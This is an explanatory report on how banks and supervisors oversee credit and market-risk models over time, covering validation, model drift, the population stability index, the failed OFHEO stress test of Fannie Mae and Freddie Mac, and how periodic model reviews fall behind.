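# Whether institutions can sustain human oversight of learned models for years

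## How banks oversee the models they use

Banks use statistical models to decide who may borrow, to estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay, and to measure how much their traders could lose. Most of these are learned models, meaning that their parameters are estimated from past data, whereas older methods used rules that somebody wrote down. Credit scoring was already more than fifty years old when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, warned banks about misusing it (OCC, 1997). The rules and staff that a bank uses to build, check, approve, monitor and retire its models are called model risk management, and supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks, check how well each bank does this. Banking is therefore one of the few fields in which people have overseen learned models under formal rules for long enough to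 show what happens to that oversight over time.

### Three kinds of model

A credit scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant. Some facts come from the application form, such as time in the present job or whether the applicant rents or owns a home, and others come from a credit bureau, such as late payments and current debts. The bank adds up the points and compares the total score with a cut-off. Where a high score means low risk, applicants at or above the cut-off get credit and those below it do not. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the examiners' manual of the agency that insures US bank deposits, some banks also set a band of scores within which a person reviews the case. The score ranks applicants by risk but does not give the probability that any of them will default.

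A probability-of-default model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within one year, meaning that a payment is more than 90 days late or the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay. The model uses data on borrowers' finances and payment history to sort them into grades or pools of similar risk, and assigns a probability to each. With its supervisor's approval, a bank may use its own default estimates to calculate how much capital it needs under the Basel Committee's international rules. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Committee's *IRB approach*, which is part of those rules, requires at least five years of data, including good and bad years, and an added margin for error. If an estimate is too low, the whole bank has less capital to absorb losses.

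Market-risk models estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading. They use the positions that traders hold at the end of the day and estimates of how far prices may move to calculate a figure called value-at-risk. This is usually the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Managers use it to set limits for traders, and it also helps determine the capital requirement.

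Banks can quickly test a model that estimates trading losses, because trading results arrive daily. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) set out a method that counts the days, out of about 250, on which the loss exceeded the model's figure. That figure should cover the loss on 99% of days, so an accurate model should produce two or three such days. Up to four raised no concern, five to nine could bring a higher capital requirement, and ten or more meant that the model was almost certainly wrong. Even with 250 results, the test can pass an inaccurate model. If the supervisor rejects any model with seven or more such days, a model that covers only 97% of days would still pass 37.5% of the time.

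### The life of a scorecard

Building a scorecard for a new credit card involves a good deal of judgement before anyone outside the modelling team sees it. The modellers start with a sample of past accounts and applications, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, according to the FDIC. They have to decide what counts as "bad", which for ordinary borrowers is usually 90 days late or worse. They also have to guess how the rejected applicants would have behaved, since the bank never lent to them. They then choose a small set of characteristics from a list that may run to hundreds, and assign the points.

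People who did not build the model then validate it. They might score a part of the sample that the modellers held back, to check whether the scores separate good accounts from bad and whether the share of bad accounts falls as the score rises. They also read the documentation and question the choices behind it. Approval then sets the product, market and range of loan sizes for which the bank may use the scorecard. The cut-off score is a business decision, because a lower one brings in more customers and more losses.

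Bank staff can overrule a credit scorecard by lending to someone who scores below the cut-off or refusing someone who scores above it. A few overrides let staff use information that the scorecard leaves out, but the FDIC warned that a great many amount to having no cut-off. Frequent overrides also spoil the data the bank would later use to judge whether the scorecard works.

The scorecard is already somewhat out of date when the bank starts using it, because it is based on years of past accounts and took time to build. The bank therefore carries out ongoing monitoring, regularly comparing inputs, outputs and results with what it expected at approval. Staff can see early on whether current applicants still resemble the original sample, but defaults take longer to appear. In an FDIC example, a bank expected 1 in 20 borrowers at a given score to default, but 5 in 20 did. The scorecard may still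 rank borrowers correctly, with low scorers doing worse than high scorers, even though it badly underestimates the risk. The remedy is to recalibrate the scorecard by keeping the points and changing the default rate assigned to each score.

Revalidation repeats the independent check on a schedule or after a trigger such as a new product. A scorecard eventually becomes less accurate, and the bank can then lend to a narrower group, move the cut-off, or build or buy a replacement. Moving the cut-off is one of the most common remedies and often the easiest, but it leaves the less accurate scorecard in place.

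### Who can do what

Banks divide this work among what the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) describes as three lines of defence. The business line, which makes the loans or the trades, owns the risk and forms the first. The risk function is part of the second; it measures and checks independently of the business. Internal audit is the third, and its job is to assure the board of directors that the other two follow the bank's policies. The supervisor stands outside the bank. Details differ from bank to bank, but the powers fall roughly like this:

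| Step | Who does it | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Business line or its modellers | Choose the sample, the meaning of "bad" and the variables |
| Validation | Risk function | Demand changes, or reject the model |
| Approval | Risk function or a senior committee | Permit, permit with limits, or refuse |
| Use | Business line | Override single decisions; move the cut-off |
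| Monitoring | Business line and risk function | Recalibrate; report a problem upwards |
| Revalidation | Risk function | Restrict the model's use; call for a rebuild |
| Retirement | Business line, sometimes at the risk function's insistence | Withdraw the model |
| Any step | Internal audit | Tell the board that a check failed or never happened |
| Any step | Supervisor | Raise the capital requirement; forbid the model |

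The roles are less separate than the table shows. Under the Basel Committee's rules for default models, a single risk unit is responsible for designing or selecting the models and also takes part in validating them. The unit must be independent of the people who make the loans, which is a weaker requirement than independence from the people who build the model.

The FDIC leaves model validation to a bank's management and has its examiners test selected parts of that work. US examiners do not validate the models themselves. A clean examination is therefore evidence about the bank's validation work, and only indirect evidence about its models.

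### The 2011 standard

Much of this practice was shaped by the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), all three agencies replaced it in April 2026. The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This included methods that relied partly or wholly on expert judgement, as long as the output was a number.

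The two agencies saw two main ways a model could do harm. It may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it does not suit. A bank can misuse a model this way without deciding to, if customers or markets change and it keeps using the model outside the conditions it was designed for.

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, covered the model's design, including the theory, the data, the choice of variables and the evidence for each. In the second, ongoing monitoring, staff verified that the inputs were accurate, that nobody had altered the code without permission and that people used the model as intended. They also compared its results with those of another model or data source, and studied overrides. If staff often overruled a model, or their overrides regularly improved on its results, the model probably needed rebuilding. The third,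 outcomes analysis, compared forecasts with what happened in a period that the modellers had not used to build the model.

A bank can do most of the first part before a model goes live. The other two never end, and they depend on people continuing to do the work, which includes reviewing each model at least once a year.

Effective challenge was a theme throughout. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined it as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It requires incentives that give the critic nothing to gain from a favourable verdict, competence in both the mathematics and the business, and enough influence that the bank acts on the criticism. As a test of influence, the agencies suggested checking whether a bank can point to actual cases in which validation led it to change a model or how it used one.

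Banks can't rely only on the people who use a model every day to oversee it. These users know the model well and often have good reason to complain, but the agencies observed that they are less likely to question a result that favours them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has little reason to object if the scorecard approves too many people.

The agencies gave hardly any numbers for how much checking is enough. They called for "appropriate" resources and for rigour that matched the bank's use of models. That made sense because the guidance covered both small local banks and the largest ones, but it also meant that the guidance set no minimum number of validators or hours.

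### Oversight decay

Oversight decay is a fall over time in the chance that somebody notices a model's fault and acts on it. A simple product shows how it can happen. Suppose that a model has a fault. For the bank to correct it, someone has to look at the model, that person has to see the fault, and someone then has to act:

chance of correction = chance that someone looks × chance that they see the fault × chance that they act

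Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened, so their product is the chance that all three steps happen. With invented numbers, that product might be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77 in the first year after approval and 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24 at the same bank some years later.

In the later figures, the bank still carries out four reviews in five, but it misses about three faults in four, up from fewer than one in four. The first factor falls when reviews are late, the second when people who knew the model leave, and the third when staff get used to ignoring warnings. A budget cut can lower all three.

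The product also gives a rough idea of which repairs would help most. If the bank in the example only catches up on its reviews, returning the first factor to 0.95, the result rises from 0.24 to about 0.29. If it instead restores the willingness to act to 0.9, the result rises to 0.43. So the number of completed reviews, which is easy to count and report, can look good while most faults go uncorrected.

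Reviewers have more than one chance to find a fault that persists. If the chance of finding it each year were independent of earlier years, a fault would go unnoticed through three years of oversight like the first year's about 1% of the time, and through three years of the later kind about 44% of the time. The true rates are probably higher than both figures, because a reviewer who starts from last year's report is liable to miss what last year's reviewer missed.

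### Why the first year proves little

A good record in the first year is weak evidence about the seventh. All three factors are likely to be near their best in the first year: the validators have just finished, the builders are still around to answer questions, and the applicants still look like the sample. A bigger difficulty is that there has been little to catch, because loans take time to go bad. FICO scores, the best-known credit bureau scores in the United States, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over 24 months, so twelve months of results cannot show whether a ranking was right. The Basel Committee notes that in some countries default rates peak several years after the loan begins. A scorecard therefore yields hardly any finished outcomes in its first year, whereas a trading model yields about 250 results, and even the test on those is imprecise.

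Faults may also have stayed hidden because there has not yet been a recession. The FDIC cautioned that models may predict poorly in a recession if their data don't include one, and the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed to calm periods as the time when loss estimates can become too optimistic. Until a fault appears, a bank that would correct 77% of faults has the same clean record as one that would correct 24%.

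### Which cases become public

Longer records exist, but outsiders see little of them. "Supervision happens behind closed doors," Tahyar (2019) told the US Senate banking committee, in testimony that called the old balance between secrecy and accountability untenable. Defenders of secrecy have traditionally argued that it protects the stability of banks and the financial system. Researchers have to rely on sources such as inquiries after large losses, penalties, court cases and the occasional summary across many banks. When a validator stops a bad model before it does damage, there is usually no record of it outside the bank.

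The public evidence covers failures more than successes, and it shows much more about how oversight fails than how often. The OCC's 1997 bulletin is an early example. OCC examiners had found staff who weren't trained to monitor scorecards, information systems too poor to track performance, scorecards used for products or regions they weren't built for, and excessive overrides. The bulletin gives no count of the banks with or without these problems.

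Public cases can understate how often oversight fails as well as overstate it. Faults that nobody noticed, or that happened to cost nothing, never become public, so the known failures are disproportionately the expensive ones. Figures that a supervisor had collected from a whole group of banks, good and bad alike, would better show how common oversight decay is, but confidentiality keeps such figures scarce.

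## How models drift after approval, and what happens when nobody revises them

A credit model's parameters stay fixed until somebody revises them, but borrowers, lenders and the economy keep changing. Drift is any change in the data, or in the link between data and outcomes, that leaves a model less accurate than it was at approval. Bank staff can measure some of these changes within weeks. Others show up only when borrowers default, which takes a year or more, and the bank keeps lending with the same model in the meantime.

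### Three changes behind drift

A hypothetical scorecard sorts borrowers into five bands of equal size. From the lowest-scoring band to the highest, the bank expects 5%, 2.5%, 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.3% of borrowers to default within a year, or 2% overall. Later, more than 2% of a year's new borrowers default, and the bank wants to know why.

Perhaps the mix of applicants has changed. Suppose the five bands, from lowest to highest, now supply 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of borrowers. The overall default rate rises to about 2.6%, even though the scorecard's predictions for each band are still correct. The bank has riskier customers and may want a higher cut-off, but it doesn't need a new model.

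A model can also drift when applicants look the same as before but their traits affect default differently. A small down payment does little harm while house prices rise, because a borrower who runs into trouble can sell the house and repay the loan. When prices fall, the sale no longer covers the debt. A scorecard built in the good years then gives the down payment too little weight and ranks some borrowers in the wrong order. The bank has to re-estimate the parameters from newer data to correct this.

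The default rate may also rise for everybody, as in a recession. If it doubles in every band, the overall rate goes from 2% to 4%, but the scorecard still ranks borrowers as well as before, so recalibrating it is enough.

These changes usually happen together. A recession changes who applies for credit, raises defaults generally, and does the most damage to borrowers with little home equity. Separating the changes is still useful because they need different remedies, and because the statistic that banks can calculate soonest responds only to a change in applicants.

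### The population stability index

That statistic is the population stability index. Analysts divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants they expected in each band, *e*, with the share they actually find there, *a*:

population stability index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

No term can be negative, so a surplus in one band cannot cancel a shortage in another. For the change in applicants described above, the sum comes to about 0.135:

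| Band | Expected share | Actual share | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Highest scores | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so 0.135 is worth a closer look. These thresholds are not adjusted for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average.

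A bank can calculate the index as soon as applications come in, because the formula doesn't use repayment data. For the same reason, the index can miss a serious fault. In the recession example, each band keeps its 20% share, so the index is zero even though the default rate doubles. In the example with riskier applicants, the index reaches 0.135 even though the scorecard predicts the default rate correctly in every band.

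*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports a case of this blind spot outside banking. A mobile operator's model predicted which customers would leave. When its developers moved the six-month test period forward one month at a time, the share of flagged customers who left soon fell sharply, and the stability index did not explain the fall.

High readings are also hard to interpret. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) followed one model, trained on 2008 loans from the online lender Lending Club, through 2018. It used the stability index and other measures that need no repayment data. The cumulative drift score reached 26.74, against an alarm threshold of 20. This is good evidence that the data had changed a lot since 2008, but the score doesn't measure how many borrowers the old model would have misjudged.

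### Testing the predicted default rate

Somebody has to count defaults to check whether a model's predicted default rates are right. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14. A count of 260 is therefore about 4.3 standard deviations above the expected number. If the model were accurate, a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

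In a smaller portfolio, the same 2.6% default rate is almost no evidence that the model is wrong. Among 500 borrowers, the bank should expect 10 defaults with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so 13 defaults is less than one standard deviation above the expected number. A validator could not reject the model on that evidence, even if it were just as wrong as the model for the larger portfolio.

Even the result for 10,000 borrowers is weaker than it looks, because defaults are correlated. Borrowers share employers, housing markets and interest rates, so a bad year hits many of them together. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is ρ, the variance of the number of defaults among *n* borrowers is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if defaults were independent. A correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation for 10,000 borrowers from 14 to about 46, which puts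 260 defaults only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number.

Adding more borrowers hardly reduces the uncertainty in the default rate, since they all live through the same year. With that correlation, the uncertainty never falls below about 0.44 percentage points, however large the portfolio. More years of results would help. Until the bank has them, managers who want to keep a model can blame excess defaults on a bad year, and they may be right. That explanation becomes less plausible if defaults exceed the forecast year after year.

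A forecast of default within one year needs a full year of results, and studies of mortgages often wait longer. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) counted a mortgage as bad if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or the loan reached an outcome such as foreclosure. By that measure, a loan made in December 2006 had no complete result until December 2008. After that wait, the lender still has to re-estimate, validate and approve the model. Banks can use early missed payments to get results sooner, but they have to guess how many will turn into defaults.

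### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In one of the fullest accounts of an unrevised default model, the supervisor built and ran the model itself. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US companies, chartered by Congress, that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee mortgage securities for investors. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and required it to write a stress test, a calculation of how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large moves in interest rates.

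OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which its *Risk-Based Capital* (2001) set out in full. A statistical model estimated the chance that a borrower would default or repay early in a given quarter. Its inputs included the age of the loan, the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value when the loan began). OFHEO estimated the model's parameters from a 10% sample of the companies' mortgages made between 1979 and 1997.

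It then adjusted the model towards the worst regional losses it could find. These were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. For the stress scenario, it assumed that house prices nationwide would follow the path they took in and around Texas from 1984 to 1993.

The test took effect in the third quarter of 2002. Every quarter, the companies sent in data on their current loans, and OFHEO ran the model on them with up-to-date house prices and interest rates. But the parameters that turned the data into default forecasts never changed while the rule was in force.

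The test was highly regarded at first. In 2002 a paper by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag, published in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported far more capital than the rule required in each of the 24 quarters it applied. They still reported a comfortable surplus for the end of March 2008, when house prices were already falling. On September 6, 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. The rescue cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

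### What newer data would have changed

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the model to find out how much its age had mattered. They could not get the companies' own loan records for the period, so they used a large commercial database that identified the companies' loans. They checked that its averages matched the official ones. They studied only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

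With its original parameters, the model predicted too few defaults between 2002 and 2006, but the errors were fairly small. They grew quickly once house prices began to fall. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and rose to 2.5% in 2008, while the model's forecast stayed near 0.5% for both years.

Next, they re-estimated the same model every quarter from the latest seven years of data, without adding any variables. This cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The biggest changes were in the parameters for borrowers' equity. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, it was 16 times as likely. Because the link between equity and default had changed, scaling up every forecast by the same factor would not have fully corrected the model.

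A third version also included credit scores, the amount of paperwork behind each loan, local unemployment and house prices by county. The forecasts improved again, and were even too high for 2008 to 2010. Most of the improvement came from unemployment and local house prices. Credit scores and missing paperwork, which feature in many accounts of careless lending before the crisis, made little difference to these forecasts.

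Frame and colleagues then put each version through the stress test. By law, the companies had to hold capital of at least 45 basis points, or 0.45%, against the mortgages they guaranteed. The test would have given a warning once estimated losses exceeded that minimum:

| Version of the default model | Losses pass 45 basis points, with OFHEO's house prices | Losses pass 45 basis points, with the actual fall in prices | Estimated loss at the takeover, with OFHEO's house prices |
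|---|---|---|---|
| Original parameters | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 51 basis points |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 170 basis points |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | About 370 basis points |

With the original parameters, the warning would have come in the same quarter as the takeover. Re-estimating the parameters, with no other changes, would have produced it three quarters earlier.

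### Why OFHEO left the parameters alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations. To re-estimate the model, it would have had to amend a regulation by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final rule. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies had to be able to anticipate their capital requirements and investors had to be able to evaluate the test.

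There was a good case for this openness, which also allowed Frame and colleagues to reconstruct the model years later. But it slowed changes and gave the companies a chance to take on risks that they knew the test measured badly.

The legal procedure can't fully explain why OFHEO left the default parameters for ordinary home loans unchanged, because it amended other parts of the rule several times. In December 2001, three months after publishing the rule, OFHEO (2001) proposed changes including a revised default model for apartment buildings. Its director, Armando Falcon, said that such a rule "will necessarily undergo periodic revision". A later notice, OFHEO's *Risk-based capital*, lists amendments in March 2002, April 2002 and February 2003. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation; Loss Severity Amendments* (2008) changed the calculation again in June 2008, less than three months before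 the takeover.

Frame and colleagues think politics made the difference. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies had powerful friends there, so its staff had reason to avoid changes that would raise the companies' capital requirements. This inference from the agency's position fits the pattern of amendments, but it does not show that anyone at OFHEO proposed re-estimating the model and lost the argument.

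### How much revision would have helped

The house-price scenario was a separate weakness. In the scenario, prices fell 11% from their peak, but actual prices fell almost 18%. The scenario also included a 2% rise over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are becoming most likely to default. With the actual fall in prices, even the original parameters would have produced a warning in the fourth quarter of 2007, the same quarter in which the re-estimated model would have produced one with OFHEO's scenario.

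An earlier presentation, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), called stale data "by far the most important" cause of the failure. The dates in their later paper don't support so strong a ranking, since a harsher scenario and newer parameters each brought the warning forward by three quarters. It is still fairer to criticize OFHEO for the stale parameters than for the scenario, because nobody there could have known how far prices would fall, whereas newer loan data existed all along.

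The two-year forecasts also need careful comparison, because Frame and colleagues gave every version of the model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. The original model's failure is more striking as a result, since it missed about three quarters of the defaults even with the right prices. But the re-estimated versions look better than they would have in 2006, when a forecaster would have had to guess the coming fall in prices. The warning dates under OFHEO's own scenario don't have this problem, but they may be slightly too early. The study dated each default back to the borrower's last payment, and OFHEO would have learned of some defaults only later.

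The test was also limited because it covered only the loans already on the companies' books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Even with the best model and the actual fall in prices, the companies looked safe for most of the period. Taken literally, the results imply that they could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues do not find plausible.

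We also don't know what OFHEO would have done with three more quarters. The companies would have had to raise a lot of money quickly, charge more for guarantees or do less business while house prices were falling. Frame and colleagues point out that this would have made mortgages harder to get and might have deepened the crisis. The case is therefore strong evidence that re-estimation makes a default model more accurate, but much weaker evidence that it would have prevented the failure.

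### When lenders change their behaviour

Re-estimation works best if the link between traits and default changes slowly enough for new data to keep up. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied a market in which lenders themselves were changing the link. They looked at subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) made between 1997 and 2006. Lenders sold about 35% of these loans to investors from 1997 to 2000, and about 70% after that.

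A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to learn things that aren't on any form, such as whether the applicant's job is at risk or an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors who buy loans can't verify this information, so they base the price on the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the documents. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore gains little from collecting that information. As more lenders stop collecting it, borrowers with a credit score of 600 become riskier as a group.

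Interest rates fit this account. In 1997 credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in the rates that borrowers paid, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. To see what this did to default models, Rajan and colleagues fitted one to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later loans. Among loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, and the model's forecast was too low by 7.8 percentage points. For 2005 and 2006 they also tried a model re-estimated on all the earlier years, and then added the actual later change in house prices. Each figure is the average shortfall in the forecast, in percentage points:

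| Year of the loans | Model from 1997–2000 | Re-estimated on all earlier years | Re-estimated, with actual later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Re-estimation removed about 40% of the error. Falling house prices explain much of the remaining error, including more than half of it for the 2006 loans. They can't explain the errors for loans made in 2004 or earlier, because national prices were still higher two years after those loans began.

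Rajan and colleagues also checked their explanation in two ways. When they predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors grew rapidly, the average error was close to zero. For loans made from 2003 onwards, the errors were larger when borrowers had supplied few documents, which is where a lender's own enquiries would have mattered most.

Monitoring the applicants would have been falsely reassuring here, because the average credit score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 over the period. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) say that lenders have an incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when the unreported ones are worse. If a bank re-estimates a model from the same reported characteristics, lenders can exploit it in the same way.

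### How fast credit models age

Kiefer and Mayock doubt that loan sales are the general explanation for why default models fail. They fitted a separate model to each year's US mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and tested it on every other year. The sales to private investors that Rajan and colleagues had studied almost disappeared after 2008, but the models kept failing. Even when given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, a model fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42% too many defaults among 2015 home-purchase loans and 52% too many among refinanced loans. They think models fail because the same facts on an application lead to different outcomes as the economy changes. The two explanations could both be right, since changes in the economy may cause errors in default models in any period, and lenders' incentives may have added to those errors before 2008.

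In these results, models did not lose accuracy at a single rate. A model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults among 2007 purchase loans, and more than 52% too few among refinanced ones. A model fitted to 2012 purchase loans remained usable for the next four years, with predictions that stayed between 20% too low and 5% too high. The 2006 model lost accuracy faster because the economy changed much more after it was fitted, so a model's age is a poor guide to when it needs revising.

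Kiefer and Mayock also tried random forests, a more flexible machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, but these usually predicted later defaults less accurately than the traditional models. Fitting to a mix of good and bad years made the traditional models more stable but did little for the random forests.

These tests make re-estimation look easier than it is. The model fitted to 2006 loans used two years of results, so no lender could have had it before the end of 2008, when the 2007 loans had already been made. The re-estimated models of Rajan and colleagues have the same advantage. The design in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) is meant to keep future information out of every decision, but it probably has this advantage too. Its model for 2015 learns from loans issued from 2012 to 2014, and at the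 start of 2015 a lender would not yet know how most of the 2014 loans had turned out.

Recent studies suggest that a model's ranking of borrowers by risk stays accurate longer than its estimates of how many will default. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three credit models on later loans. It measured ranking as the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores were modest, at 0.612 to 0.659, but did not fall over time. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. A higher default rate alone can worsen the Brier score, so this result does not show that the link between borrowers' traits and default had changed.

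In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), three models that predict default ranked later borrowers only somewhat less well than earlier ones. That is reassuring for a bank that uses scores only to decide whom to accept. It is much less reassuring for a bank that uses the probabilities to set interest rates or capital, because they can become inaccurate even when the ranking holds up. A bank that monitors only the ranking could miss that error.

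Some models lose accuracy much more slowly than others. *DefaultGNN* (2026) introduced a model that predicts company defaults from records of who buys from whom. Its developers trained it on data from 2018 and tested it on each later year through 2023. It kept most of its accuracy, while two standard methods lost substantially more. When the developers also trained it on data from 2019 and 2020, it came close to its same-year accuracy in later years, or exceeded it. Developers have an interest in showing their model at its best, so a lender would want to see the result repeated elsewhere.

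Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, found that the main predictors of default on loans between individuals stayed the same from 2017 to 2021, but defaults on short loans became harder to predict during the pandemic. Repayments on these loans took a larger share of borrowers' incomes, so a sudden loss of income that nobody could have foreseen when the loan was made did more harm.

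Fraud models can degrade faster than this, perhaps because fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fraud model over four successive periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell by 24%. A related measure that covers every possible alarm threshold fell by 46%. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher on F1 than the original, but their accuracy also declined.

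## How periodic reviews fall behind

Routine monitoring can miss drift, so banks also re-examine their models periodically, whether or not anything seems wrong. These reviews fall behind when more are due than a bank's validators can finish. A review can also finish on time and achieve very little, which is harder for outsiders to see.

### Annual review and full revalidation

From 2011 to April 2026, guidance from the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve called for US banks to review every model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The review was meant to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the bank's existing checks on it were enough. The reviewer could "simply affirm previous validation work", suggest updates to it, or call for more.

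A full revalidation is a much bigger job, in which validators go back over the design, data and assumptions, rerun the tests and update the documents. The two agencies called it good practice to do this for all models "at some fixed interval", but let each bank choose the interval.

A bank could therefore comply for years with short memos, each relying on the one before, without repeating the thorough check it did at the start. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks, which are mostly small and local, to validate their models every year. The OCC (2026) cited this clarification when it replaced the guidance.

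### One revalidation, step by step

Suppose a bank approved a scorecard for car loans three years ago and now has to revalidate it. The bank starts with its inventory of models, because nobody schedules a review of a model that isn't listed. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommended that the inventory cover models in use, in development and recently retired.

Many model inventories are incomplete. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, and about three quarters had at least 75% of their models in the inventory. These are the banks' own estimates, and a bank can't easily count models it hasn't found. Newer systems are often missing. Fewer than 30% of European banks have brought generative AI and AI agents into model risk management, according to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management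 in the age of AI*.

Some omissions may be deliberate. In a discussion held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), heads of model risk at ten British banks and building societies talked about the incentive to "de-classify" models to reduce the work, since nobody has to validate a spreadsheet that no longer counts as a model.

Next, the bank gives the scorecard a risk tier, based on how complex it is and how much money depends on it. The tier determines how often and how thoroughly validators review the model. Lowering the tier postpones the next review and reduces the work involved, without anyone missing a deadline. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has seen inventories that contradict the bank's own policy. In one example in the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the policy rated every AI model as at least medium complexity,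 but the inventory listed some as low. The PRA did not say how many banks did this, or whether they did it by mistake or to save effort.

A model's tier sets the due date for its review, but managers can extend it. Each extension may sound reasonable, especially if a new version of the scorecard is expected soon and would make the review a waste of time. If the new version is late, the old one stays in use without a fresh check. Deadlines set by the supervisor sometimes interfere with reviews too. *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, a trade press article, reports that the timetable for US stress tests kept banks from properly validating the models behind their scenarios.

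A bank can also let staff use a model before anyone has finished validating it. The OCC examiners' handbook allows this as a temporary exception if the bank sets a date for finishing the work and limits how staff use the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also allows it for an urgent business need. But if managers renew a six-month exception every six months, staff can keep using the model indefinitely without it ever passing validation.

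The validator then asks for documents, recent loan data, monitoring reports and a record of overrides. If the material arrives late or incomplete, the validator has to wait or use the file from the last review. Evidence is hardest to get for models bought from outside vendors. ProSight (2026), a US financial industry association, surveyed banks on their model risk practices, and 48% said that at most a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of an independent validation. Yet 96% had not dropped any vendor over such failings in three years. Without a credible threat to drop the vendor, a validator is unlikely to get better documents.

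A hurried validator may only rerun the developers' old tests on newer data. This can reveal a fall in accuracy, but not a weakness that the old tests couldn't detect. The PRA noted that developers often test models on carefully prepared data and then use them in much messier conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic.

The validator writes up each fault as a finding and rates its severity, which affects how quickly the bank must fix it, so the business has a reason to argue for a lower rating. Taking a faulty model out of use is a stronger response, but expensive when thousands of loan decisions depend on the model. In ProSight's survey, 40% of respondents said their bank would pause a model after a severe enough finding from a review.

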